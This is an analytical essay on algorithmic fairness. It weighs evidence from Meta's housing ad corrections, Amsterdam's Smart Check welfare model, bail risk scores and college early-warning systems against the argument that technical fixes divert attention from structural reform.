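The targets also give every ad the same weight, however many people see it. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, Imana and colleagues found that the largest 19 per cent received 79 per cent of the impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet its main target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers show that the settlement allows this, but they don't show that Meta has done it.

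They then tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns aimed separately at white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In the great majority of 36 comparisons with Meta's system, the split campaigns reached more Black users, more white users, more men and more women for the same money. Meta's design therefore caused the loss of reach, and a different design could spread ads across groups without reducing reach.

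Ordinary housing advertisers couldn't do this themselves, because Meta doesn't let them target by race or sex. Meta could do it for them, using the kind of estimates it already makes. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal impressions, since some groups can cost more to reach. The researchers offer the method as evidence that better designs exist, rather than as a finished replacement.

Legal targets also seem to have made a difference. In October 2023, Meta voluntarily extended the system to US employment and credit ads, which the settlement's targets don't cover. When the researchers gave the hair ad an employment or credit label, Black users received 55 to 60 per cent of the impressions, much closer to the uncorrected result than to the result with the housing label. This was only one ad, shown to three audiences, but it suggests that a company may apply the same correction less strictly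 when no court is checking.

All this evidence is about who saw an ad, so it doesn't show whether the correction helped anyone find a home. It also covers only sex and race, as Ebadolahi points out, although the government's complaint included religion, disability, family status and national origin.

### Amsterdam's welfare checks

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and sometimes visit an applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and the city hoped to put fewer people through them.

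The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reconstructs the experiment. The journalists obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants. They report that the city took the risk of discrimination seriously. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after a search for child-benefit fraud, guided partly by an algorithm, led to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents.

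Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, such as their assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each piece of information adds to a score. According to the city's description, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the model only gave advice. One employee would check whether a flagged application merited investigation, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

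Smart Check's training data came from 3,400 earlier investigations, so it had the selective labels problem. The city knew the results only for people it had already chosen to investigate.

Officials decided that a fair model would be equally likely to flag people who had done nothing wrong for investigation, whatever their group. The first version failed this test in May 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which institutions rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

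The developers corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among applicants who had made significant errors, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. In tests, the new model was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It also appeared to be 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers.

The city then tried Smart Check on live applications, from April to July 2023 according to the Algorithm Register. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and a caseworker reviewed the same ones. It flagged more people than it was supposed to and was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look. The bias had also changed direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The journalists found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children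 more often, which the city had not checked.

It is not clear why the bias reversed. One possible reason is that the developers had balanced the model on people caseworkers already suspected, while the pilot covered ordinary applicants. Weights that equalise errors in one population can easily fail to do so in another. The developers might have found better weights with more testing, and the project manager wanted about 12 more months for it.

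Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. The model's entry in the public register, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than the staff.

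Ending the pilot returned every decision to the caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that this was also a choice. The city had promised a report on human bias in the process but postponed it several times.

### What the model is compared with

Smart Check did better than its uncorrected version in tests but no better than the caseworkers in real use. The choice of comparison matters as much in research on bail, where a simulation and a study of real courts give very different impressions of what a risk score can do.

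In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared a model with judges in New York City, who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. The main outcome was whether a defendant failed to return to court. Nobody can observe this for people in jail, so the researchers made use of the fact that some judges are stricter than others:

1. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record.
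2. They had the model pick the riskiest of these people to jail, until it was jailing as large a share of defendants as a stricter judge.
3. They compared the results with those of the stricter judge, who had seen a similar mix of cases.

In the simulation, the model could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more failures to appear. Without a fairness constraint, Black and Hispanic defendants made up about the same share of those jailed under the model as of those jailed by the judges. When the researchers required equal release rates for all racial groups, failures to appear still fell by about 23 per cent, so the constraint removed little of the model's improvement over the judges.

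This simulation assumes that the model makes every decision, but in real courts judges can ignore its score. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. Judges changed their practice significantly at first, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. The effect then faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes before trial also rose.

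Judges in mostly white rural areas relaxed their bail practices more in response to the scores than judges elsewhere did, so white defendants across the state benefited more. Once Stevenson allowed for regional trends, the scores had no effect on racial disparities in detention. The statewide gap came from how judges used the scores, so an audit of the scores alone could not have predicted it.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated replacing judges with a model, while Stevenson compared judges' decisions before and after a Kentucky law required them to consult a score. Kentucky's scoring tool was also much simpler than the model, so judges' behaviour may not explain all of the difference in results. The simulation is good evidence that better predictions could allow courts to jail fewer people, but the Kentucky study is better evidence of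 what happens when a legislature gives judges a score and leaves the decision to them.

Neither study compares the model with a larger change in policy. For example, a state could release nearly everyone accused of minor offences and text them reminders of their court dates. Amsterdam could have stopped investigating applicants unless it had specific evidence against them. A corrected model might be fairer than a caseworker but still worse than one of these policies.

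### Corrections to a model the college can't change

Many institutions buy models from vendors and can't see or change how the models work. *Fairness Theatre*, published in September 2026, examines what a college can do in this position. Colleges use early warning systems to predict which new students are unlikely to finish their programmes, so that advisers can offer them help.

The researchers had 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. They could not experiment on the vendor's live model, so they built one of the same general type. They applied six published corrections without looking inside the model or changing it, and tested them on 42,138 students whose records they had set aside.

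The uncorrected model flagged 24 per cent of domestic students and 8 per cent of international ones. It missed some students who went on to leave or fail, and it flagged some who would have graduated anyway. The table shows how three of the corrections affected both kinds of mistake.

| Correction and group | Struggling students missed, before | Struggling students missed, after | Successful students wrongly flagged, before | Successful students wrongly flagged, after |
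|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping predictions to equalise results by gender: women | 56.1% | 83.7% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| Flipping predictions to equalise results by gender: men | 40.6% | 73.4% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| Favouring the smaller group: international | 56.3% | 77.3% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Favouring the smaller group: domestic | 43.8% | 43.8% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Flagging about half of each group: international | 56.3% | 8.7% | 1.9% | 50.0% |
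| Flagging about half of each group: domestic | 43.8% | 16.4% | 7.9% | 37.1% |

The correction by gender achieved equal opportunity by predicting success for almost everyone, so the model now recognised nearly all successful men and nearly all successful women. The college's fairness figures would improve while most of the struggling students dropped off advisers' lists, a result the researchers call fairness theatre.

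In the second case, the correction was based on the assumption that the smaller group was at a disadvantage. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often than for domestic students. The correction changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and widened the gap. Another correction based on the same assumption widened it slightly more.

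When the researchers set that second correction to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate, the gap shrank from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points, but the share of struggling domestic students who were missed rose from 43.8 to 49.9 per cent. Here, students predicted to succeed are offered no help, so treating that prediction as the favourable result can harm the group that receives it more often.

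*Fairness Theatre* attributes such mistakes partly to vendor contracts, which keep colleges from examining the model. The contracts explain why a college can't retrain the model, but they are a less convincing explanation for the assumption about group size. The researchers chose that assumption when they adapted the methods, and they discovered the problem by comparing predictions with student records, which a college with the same records could also do.

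The last correction in the table finds far more of the students who need help, which makes it more promising than the researchers allow. They describe it as equalising harm because it wrongly flags so many successful students. The correction would be impractical if every flag led to a meeting, since a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have to assign about 100 students to each adviser in the first weeks of term. It could work if a flag led only to an email about tutoring and financial aid. The college could also hire more advisers, which would let it flag more students even without a fairness correction.

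The other corrections changed little for most students. None reliably helped the 154 students whose gender the college recorded as unknown, a category that combines non-binary students with those who gave no answer. The test data included only 42 of these students, too few to measure any effect precisely.

These results come from a replica of one college's system, so the exact percentages may not apply to a vendor's product. The study also can't show whether the students on advisers' lists would have benefited, and it cites limited evidence that early warning systems reduce the number of students who leave. The college's definition of failure is another limitation, because it includes students who transfer to another institution and may be doing well there.

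### Which failures support the sceptic

Poor measures are weak evidence for the sceptic's claim that correcting models has little value until society changes. A court could require Meta to count people instead of impressions, and could forbid it to meet the targets by showing ads to fewer people. Neither change depends on ending housing segregation. The manufacturer in the health-care study also used a poor measure as its target variable, and reduced the disparity in its own data by choosing a better one.

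A single case of poor implementation doesn't support the sceptic's argument much either. Splitting the budget worked better than Meta's bidding system, and a college can check which group is worse off before choosing a correction. The sceptic might reply that institutions will usually pick whatever satisfies the rule with the least effort. The results for employment and credit ads are consistent with that, but they also suggest that binding targets can improve a company's behaviour. Such targets are a modest structural remedy, and a government can impose them without first ending the wider inequality.

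The Kentucky judges' response is better evidence for the sceptic. A more accurate or fairer score would not have stopped them from going back to their old habits. This supports the milder complaint that technical work is not enough, since its benefits depend on the institution that uses the score. But a state can require judges to give reasons when they depart from a recommendation, and it can publish how often they depart. These changes to how courts work are much smaller than the social change the sceptic wants to wait for.

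The most serious problem is a system with a mistaken purpose, because correcting it may only spread an unjustified burden more evenly. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a committee that included people on benefits, and in March 2022 the council told the city to abandon Smart Check. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

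A simple calculation supports the council's point about proportion. Three per cent of 1,600 applications is 48 cases of fraud. A model that caught all 48 and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the other applicants would lead to investigations of about 155 people who had not committed fraud, or about three for every person who had. This could happen even if the model's error rate were the same for every nationality. Smart Check also looked for significant mistakes in applications, which are probably more common than fraud, so its real ratio could have been better.

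This objection also applies to the caseworkers, who investigate people for the same reason, so removing the model doesn't answer it. It also doesn't apply to every model used on poor people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find residents who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. If that model made a mistake, someone might spend a few minutes reading an unnecessary letter, rather than face a delayed payment and a visit from an investigator.

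## Whether fairness work weakens or strengthens the push for structural change

Correcting a model could help the people it scores but still slow reform, if it persuaded voters or legislators that the wider problem was under control. That would support the sceptic's third premise, at least for public attention. A study of a biased algorithm could instead speed up reform by giving campaigners evidence, publicity and a specific demand.

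Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argued in a 2018 essay that "solving" bias in AI was a diversion. Weinberg (2022), in *Rethinking Fairness*, a survey of 58 critical works, finds three complaints in the essay. The first is that treating bias as a computing problem hides its social causes. The second is that fixing bias can backfire, as when more accurate facial recognition makes women of colour easier to watch. The third is that work on bias distracts from larger questions, such as who profits from automated systems and who is harmed by them. Powles and Nissenbaum wrote that the focus on bias had "limited the entire imagination of ethics, law, and the media as well".

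### How fairness work could hold back reform

Researchers can lose sight of an injustice when they turn it into a problem that a computer can solve. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) trace this to the habit of describing a system only by its inputs and outputs, which computer science students learn on their first day. Such a description leaves out whatever surrounds the system.

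Suppose a bail tool recommends releasing 600 of 1,000 Black defendants and 600 of 1,000 white defendants. If judges follow all its release recommendations for white defendants but overrule a fifth of those for Black defendants, 600 white and 480 Black defendants are released. The tool still passes its fairness test, and a researcher who studies only the tool has no reason to examine the judges' decisions.

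Companies have sometimes narrowed a debate in this way on purpose. According to historical research that Weinberg cites, American credit-scoring companies in the 1970s used claims of statistical objectivity to oppose a ban on their scores. When civil rights and feminist activists objected to insurers' pricing by risk group, the insurance industry presented fairness as a complex technical matter. The argument moved from whether insurers should group people this way to whether their predictions were accurate. These examples don't establish that the activists would otherwise have won.

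A bias audit can also make a product look better than it is. Narayanan's main example is software that screens job applicants through recorded video interviews or simple games. Vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its scores predict job performance. Journalists who tested one video tool, Retorio, got a much higher score for the same candidate by digitally adding a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face.

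A tool can pass a bias audit without predicting anything. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, 500 of each would do it well, and the software decides each application by a coin toss. In each group, it will accept about half of the good candidates and half of the poor ones. Selection rates and error rates will be about the same for men and women, even though the selections are unrelated to how well anyone would do the job.

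American employment law can reinforce this problem. Selbst and colleagues explain that a disparate-impact case starts with a gap in selection rates, often judged by the four-fifths rule. The employer must show that its test is related to the job and necessary for the business only after that gap is established. Applicants can then point to an equally effective test that discriminates less. If an employer removes the gap from its software's results, it protects applicants from one wrong, but it may never have to show that the software works.

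Narayanan thinks these tools harm applicants even when every group does equally well, because people have to perform for a machine whose tasks may have nothing to do with the job. Employers use them mostly for low-paid work, such as retail and call centres, and rarely to hire the engineers who build them. A fairness measure that compares applicants within one system can't detect this difference between jobs.

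In this account, the underlying problem is that employers don't know how to choose staff. The software covers up that problem and the audit patches the software, which is why Narayanan calls fairness work in hiring a bandage for a bandage. The argument is convincing about what audits leave out, but it is weaker evidence that fairness work diverts attention from structural change, because vendors might have sold equally useless tools if nobody had ever asked about bias.

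Companies can also use the language of fairness to deflect demands for larger changes. Rodrigo Ochigame, who worked on AI ethics as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, wrote that academic research in the field had helped shift discussion from legal limits on technologies such as facial recognition to voluntary principles and technical adjustments. Weinberg describes how Uber might use a fairness measure to avoid larger changes. The company could give drivers of every race and sex the same chance of finding passengers and similar earnings, while its software held down pay for all of them.

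Industry-funded research doesn't always reach the conclusions a company would want. The US National Science Foundation funded Weinberg's survey through a programme it ran with Amazon to encourage wider acceptance of AI, and the survey lists reasons to doubt that programme's approach.

Narayanan reports that organisations have been more willing to fix statistical gaps than to give people explanations and appeals. They may be conceding a small demand to avoid a bigger one, but cost could explain this just as well, because an engineer can adjust a model once, while staff have to spend time on every appeal.

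Fairness work might do the most damage where it improves a system its owner should abandon. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. Courts that used such scores before trial would still be jailing people for what they might do, and a debate about error rates would not address that practice.

But findings of bias have also led institutions to drop systems. Amazon scrapped a program for screening CVs after discovering that it penalised women, and Amsterdam ended Smart Check after its pilot produced biased results. Narayanan counts Amazon's decision among the field's few successes, along with the changes Meta made to its ad delivery and British police officers made to a risk tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan adds that none of these would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action.

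### How measuring bias could help reform

In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020) accept much of the criticism. They worry, for example, that a college could equalise admission offers between groups as a substitute for the harder work of improving schools in poor neighbourhoods. But they argue that computing research can support deeper reform as a diagnostic, formalizer, rebuttal or synecdoche, and they warn of a hazard in each role.

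Diagnostic research measures a problem without claiming to solve it. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, for instance, tested commercial face-analysis programs and found that they performed significantly worse on women and people with darker skin. Abebe and colleagues think such work is less likely to replace reform because it doesn't offer a fix. But a measurement can turn into a target. US regulators meant the four-fifths rule as a guide to which hiring tests deserved a closer look, but some practitioners enforce the ratio strictly and overlook other kinds of discrimination. A diagnosis can also fail to prompt action. Governments know a lot about the extent of homelessness and still lack the will to end it.

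Computing acts as a formalizer when it forces people to state exactly what they want. Suppose a city can give one subsidy to prevent a family's financial ruin. To choose the family with an algorithm, the city would have to state exactly what it wants the subsidy to achieve.

| | Chance of ruin without the subsidy | Chance of ruin with it |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 90% | 80% |
| Family B | 40% | 10% |

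If the city wants to minimise the expected number of ruined families, it should help Family B, which would bring the number to 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, compared with 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 if it helped Family A. If it wants to protect the worst-off family, it should help Family A, whose risk would otherwise stay at 90 per cent. Abebe and colleagues cite a proof that two goals of this kind can rank households in exactly the opposite order. A council can promise to "help struggling families" without choosing between these goals, but somebody has to choose before a programmer can write the software.

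The people who write a formula may measure whatever is convenient. Many bail tools predict whether a defendant will miss a court date, because courts have records of that. Under the law, fleeing or being likely to hurt someone matters more, and many people miss court because they lack transport or are confused about the time. A tool that doesn't separate these absences from flight exaggerates the danger. Formulas also tend to judge people one at a time, which draws attention away from the policies they live under.

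Technical research can serve as a rebuttal by showing that a proposed system won't work. When US immigration officials planned software to predict whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society", a group of computing scholars wrote that no computational method could assess this reliably. The government later dropped the plan. Proofs that fairness measures conflict when base rates differ can also serve as rebuttals, because they rule out a whole class of technical solutions.

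Narayanan describes a study on the value of liberty that goes further than either example. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a particular crime and spending a given time in jail. The answers implied that even short jail stays do grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention. This quantitative argument for a structural remedy would hold even for a tool with no racial disparity.

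When critics argue that a tool doesn't work, officials may respond by asking for a better one. Abebe and colleagues cite the criminologist Kevin Haggerty, who noticed that opponents of surveillance cameras kept arguing that the cameras didn't work, which seemed to encourage the development of more powerful systems. Conversely, a social media company could wrongly use the fact that software can't find all hate speech as an excuse not to look for any.

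Criticism of a computer system can serve as a synecdoche, a part that stands for the whole, by drawing attention to a larger social problem. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* is about three American computer systems used to decide who gets welfare in Indiana, rank homeless people for housing in Los Angeles and predict child abuse in a Pennsylvania county. Eubanks's main concern is poverty, but Abebe and colleagues think the book reached more people because it was about technology. The risk is that readers will blame the software and forget about poverty. When a Finnish company paid a prison for inmates' work on training an AI system, technology reporters covered the story as news about AI, although cheap prison labour is much older than AI.

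Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein also argue that discrimination can be easier to detect in an algorithm than in a person. A recruiter who rejects a woman can always give a reason other than her sex, and nobody can rerun the decision with a man's name on the application. To measure discrimination by recruiters, economists have to send employers thousands of invented applications. With a model, an investigator can change one word in an application, run the model again, and repeat the test thousands of times. The investigator can also check which outcome the model predicts, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the health-care program.

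Narayanan is sceptical of fairness work in general but agrees that bias is easier to measure in a centralised automated system than in scattered human decisions. Amsterdam, for instance, measured its caseworkers' bias when it needed a baseline for Smart Check.

The advantage depends on access, which a company can deny by keeping its model secret. Abebe and colleagues also note that legal restrictions have hindered researchers who test websites in violation of the owners' terms. Investigators also have to think of the right test, since one that varies only applicants' names can miss a bias against their dialect.

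### Evidence on attention and anger

Narayanan admits that it is hard to test whether small improvements forestall deeper reform. A researcher would need to know what campaigners, companies and legislators would have done if nobody had corrected the algorithms. The nearest controlled evidence comes from climate policy, where researchers can test whether offering people an easy measure makes them less willing to support a demanding one.

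In six survey experiments, behavioural scientists asked respondents to imagine they were policymakers. The policies were a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a "nudge" that would enrol households in a renewable energy plan by default but let them opt out. In some experiments, half the respondents could choose only whether to adopt the tax, while the other half could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In others, everyone considered both policies, but in different orders. Some respondents considered pensions instead, with an expansion of Social Security as the demanding policy and automatic enrolment in a savings plan as the nudge.

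| Demanding policy and nudge | Support when the policy stood alone or came first | Support when the nudge was also on offer or came first |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, energy nudge | 70% | 55% |
| Same, repeated with more people | 72% | 63% |
| Carbon tax described as costly, energy nudge | 46% | 38% |
| Same description, new respondents | 45% | 26% |
| Carbon tax described as costly, pension nudge | 44% | 44% |
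| Carbon tax, energy nudge, varied order | 61% | 43% |
| Social Security, pension nudge, varied order | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax, varied order, public policy graduates | 76% | 59% |
| Social Security, varied order, public policy graduates | 64% | 54% |

Each drop of ten points or less could be due to chance, but together the climate results show a clear effect. The pension nudge didn't change support for the carbon tax, so respondents weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Considering the tax first didn't change support for the nudge either. People seemed to like the idea that a painless measure would be enough, and they rated the nudge about as effective as the tax or more so, although the tax would cut emissions much more.

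In the final experiment, support for the tax was 70 per cent when it came first and 60 per cent when the nudge came first. It rose to 72 per cent when the researchers explained beforehand that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions. Support for the nudge barely changed, at 82 per cent without the explanation and 79 per cent with it. For defenders of technical remedies, this suggests that the diversion depends on exaggerating what the smaller measure can do. A bank that corrects its credit model could, for example, publish how much of the approval gap comes from the wealth gap, which the correction does not change.

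*Costly Distractions*, by Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, offers a broader explanation, which is that individual and systemic policies complement each other in principle but compete for the limited attention of the public and policymakers. In *The i-Frame and the s-Frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2022) urge researchers who study ways to change individual behaviour to consider how their work affects larger reforms. But a 2025 study in Australia and Iran found that exposure to individual climate solutions did not reduce support for systemic ones.

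The survey is also only loosely comparable to debates about algorithms. A carbon tax costs respondents money, which gives them a reason to prefer the nudge, while a new right of appeal against a bank would cost most people very little. The respondents also made a hypothetical choice in a survey lasting a few minutes, whereas a political campaign lasts for years and includes people who point out what the easy measure leaves undone.

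Experiments about algorithms have mostly measured people's anger. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, with participants from the United States, Britain and Norway, for *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In the first, 240 Americans read that either a human resources specialist or an algorithm had rated CVs in a way that disadvantaged women.

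Across the studies, people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, mainly because they thought an algorithm could not be motivated by prejudice. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. Among more than 150 Norwegian technology workers, even those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by the algorithm. People became angrier if they learned that the algorithm was built by male programmers at a company known for sexism.

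Bigman and colleagues suggest that this could weaken collective action against systemic discrimination. That would be a serious drawback of automating decisions. It also weakens the hope that an algorithm will draw attention to an old injustice, since a book about software may reach more readers but make them less angry. But the experiments aren't evidence against fairness work, because they compared a biased algorithm with a biased person. Testing the diversion argument would require comparing a biased algorithm with a corrected one.

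Another of their results weakens the concern about audits. Companies got less credit for reducing inequality when an algorithm did it than when employees did. If this is also true outside the laboratory, a vendor that advertises a fair algorithm may win over less of the public than critics fear, though it could still reassure the employers who buy the product.

Insurance customers reacted similarly to biased prices. In an experiment described in University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024), some people learned that a sales manager had set an insurer's prices, and others learned that an algorithm had. People thought prices that varied by demographic group were fairer when an algorithm had set them, and they were more willing to buy. The company did not get this benefit from using an algorithm when it charged poorer customers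 less.

Nobody appears to have tested the diversion argument directly with an experiment. Researchers could tell three groups about a lender whose model rejects too many creditworthy applicants from a poorer neighbourhood. The second group would also learn that the lender had corrected the model, and the third would learn both this and how large a gap remained. The researchers could then ask all three groups how strongly they support housing grants and appeal rights. If support were lower than in the first group only among the second, the remedy would be more honest publicity about corrections. If it were equally lower in the second and third groups, the sceptic's premise that technical fixes weaken support for structural change would look much stronger.

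Real campaigns provide rougher evidence, and facial recognition is the most instructive case because both predictions came true. After Buolamwini and Gebru published their results, Microsoft and IBM reported that they had made their programs more accurate for women and people with darker skin. Critics had warned about this kind of response. In 2017, the activist Nabil Hassein wrote that making police facial recognition equally accurate for every race was a very different project from restricting its use. But further research and advocacy followed, and by early 2020 several American cities had banned the police from using the technology. The corrections didn't prevent those bans, although we can't know whether more cities would have acted if the companies hadn't made them.

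In a similar case, Eubanks criticised Los Angeles's housing system for treating shelter as a scarce resource to allocate rather than a right. According to Abebe and colleagues, the mayor's 2016 homelessness strategy benefited from that system, and funding for low-income housing and homelessness services then increased. The system may have helped secure that money by making the shortage visible, or the money might have come anyway.

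This evidence supports a limited version of the third premise, that an easy measure can reduce support for a harder one when people think the easy one solves the problem. The evidence doesn't support the claim that correcting algorithms generally has this effect, and the facial recognition campaign is hard to reconcile with that claim.

### Political choices in technical form

Narayanan also argues that fairness work invites a backlash. Somebody has to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable and who should bear the burden of closing it, but fairness work appeals to reformers partly because it seems to avoid a political fight. Redistribution divides American voters, while enforcing discrimination law in software sounds like a job for experts. Solon Barocas warned in 2017 that many fairness projects might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people noticed.

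In 2016, for example, journalists found that the areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery covered more than twice as large a share of white residents as of Black ones. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for cost and efficiency. Narayanan suspects that its system reflected the effects of segregation and unequal incomes. An engineer could easily write a rule that equalised coverage, but no calculation can determine how much of a country's past injustice a company should pay to correct. Narayanan thinks that question belongs in democratic politics, and that supporters of fairness work have neglected the task of changing public opinion, partly because they consider it too slow.

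Selbst and colleagues raise a similar objection about process. Communities argue about what fairness means and change their minds over time, so a programmer who hard-codes one definition takes a side in that argument, often without telling anyone.

However, choosing a model can involve a trade-off between fairness and accuracy even if no one writes it down. Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, defend fairness measures on this ground, drawing on the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth. A model that could be made fairer without losing accuracy is a bad model. With any other model, whoever chose it has already traded some fairness for accuracy, or the reverse.

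The fairness penalty λ is the weight a developer gives to closing a gap. If the lender with perfect foresight approves 600 people from the wealthier group and 400 from the poorer one, instead of 500 from each, it has in effect set λ at 0.5 or less. Lenders that have never heard of λ and managers who decide by instinct also choose a weight, without knowing it. Writing the number down gives customers and regulators something specific to dispute.

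Watson and colleagues add that opponents of these tools often want to remove them because past decisions were biased, but removing them can return decisions to the institutions that made the biased ones. They also concede that companies can choose whichever measure makes a system look fair, and that auditors who want to keep their clients may be lenient. A fairness measurement that a company keeps private therefore does little for democracy. Abebe and colleagues concede the same about their formalizer role, since having to make a choice doesn't guarantee that anyone will make it openly.

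Narayanan also wants institutions to state the goals of their systems in a form the public can understand, so the two sides are closer here than they seem. They still disagree about whether openness would help. A bank that published its value of λ would answer the charge that it hides its politics, but it would also give opponents of redistribution an easier target.

Structural reform would face the same opponents as the technical remedy. A voter who objects to a lower credit cut-off for a poorer group may well object to paying for grants towards its members' first homes, so the unpopularity of redistribution is no reason to prefer the structural remedy. The technical remedy is faster because a bank can change its model without winning a vote, but people who had no say in the change may be less inclined to defend it when others attack it.

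## What builders and users owe when the injustice began elsewhere

Bloomberg journalists found by accident in April 2016 that Amazon's same-day delivery, which was free for subscribers to Amazon Prime, skipped many Black neighbourhoods. Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016) describes how David Ingold, a graphics artist who had once reported from Chicago, noticed that the service didn't go to the city's South Side. The service covered about 2.2 million people in Chicago and left out about half a million in that mostly Black area, according to Fortune (2016). Community leaders pointed out that such neighbourhoods often had few grocery shops and that many residents had no car, so they needed deliveries more than most customers did.

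Amazon cited cost, and Brueck (2016) reported that the company had to use its own drivers and local couriers because same-day parcels couldn't go through the postal system. Amazon had not created segregation or unequal pay, but under its delivery map, people who lived with both got worse service.

Whether Amazon owed those people anything depends partly on how it drew the map, which outsiders don't know in detail. To compare the moral arguments, suppose a model forecast the profit from each ZIP code using two accurate facts: the number of Prime members there and the distance from the nearest warehouse. Poorer areas had fewer members because fewer people could afford the fee.

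### Responsibility without blame

People usually hold someone responsible for a harm only if that person had enough control over it and knew what they were doing. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, argue that these conditions are hard to meet when AI adds to inequality, because many people and technologies contribute to a system and even its engineers may be unable to explain its results. Amazon controlled its map and could have compared it with census data, but it had no control over the history that made the South Side poor.

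Iris Marion Young proposed a second kind of responsibility for such cases, shared by everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust process, whether or not they are to blame. It is a forward-looking duty to change the process, and people can fulfil it only by acting together. On this view, the social origin of a bias doesn't excuse Amazon, landlords, city planners or Prime's other customers.

Young thought some people owed more than others, and that people should consider how much power they have, how far they benefit, what interest they have in change and what groups they can act through. In the Amazon case, the company had the power, and customers in the served areas benefited. Residents of the excluded areas had the strongest interest in change and knew best what they lacked. Senator Ed Markey wrote to Amazon's chief executive about Roxbury, a poorer part of Boston that the service had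 skipped. About two weeks after the first reports, Amazon promised to serve every ZIP code in its 27 same-day cities, according to Fortune's *Amazon Bows To Pressure To Bring Same-Day Deliveries To Poor Areas* (2016).

Lin and Chen apply Young's idea to each stage of building medical AI. An injustice can begin with the choice of problem. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which is similarly severe and mostly affects Black people. A developer who makes a cystic fibrosis model equally accurate for every race has done nothing to narrow that funding gap, which is mainly up to funders.

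Developers have more control over what a model learns to predict. Patients from disadvantaged groups report more knee pain than doctors' readings of their X-rays explain. Lin and Chen describe a project in which Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from a diverse set of patients to predict the pain patients reported instead of the doctors' gradings. The model explained much more of the difference in pain between groups than the gradings did. This suggests that the doctors' guidelines, which drew mostly on white British patients decades earlier, missed physical causes of pain. The builders could help correct a bias that began in medicine.

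Young's account is much less useful for deciding whether a particular company has done enough. If nearly everyone shares a duty to reform society, Amazon could claim to have done its part by funding a charity, without changing its map. Lin and Chen acknowledge that critics find the theory too vague about what each person must do, and that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum rejects the idea that this kind of responsibility involves no blame.

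### Making an earlier injustice worse

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, defends a more specific duty not to compound injustice, which applies to how a company treats the person it is making a decision about. A decision compounds an injustice if the decision-maker takes the injustice, or its direct effects, as a reason for acting and so makes the harm worse.

In one of her examples, a woman named Amy has an abusive partner and is therefore more likely to die in the coming year. A life insurer that prices accurately will charge her more. The insurer didn't abuse Amy, but it would be using the abuse as its reason to disadvantage her further.

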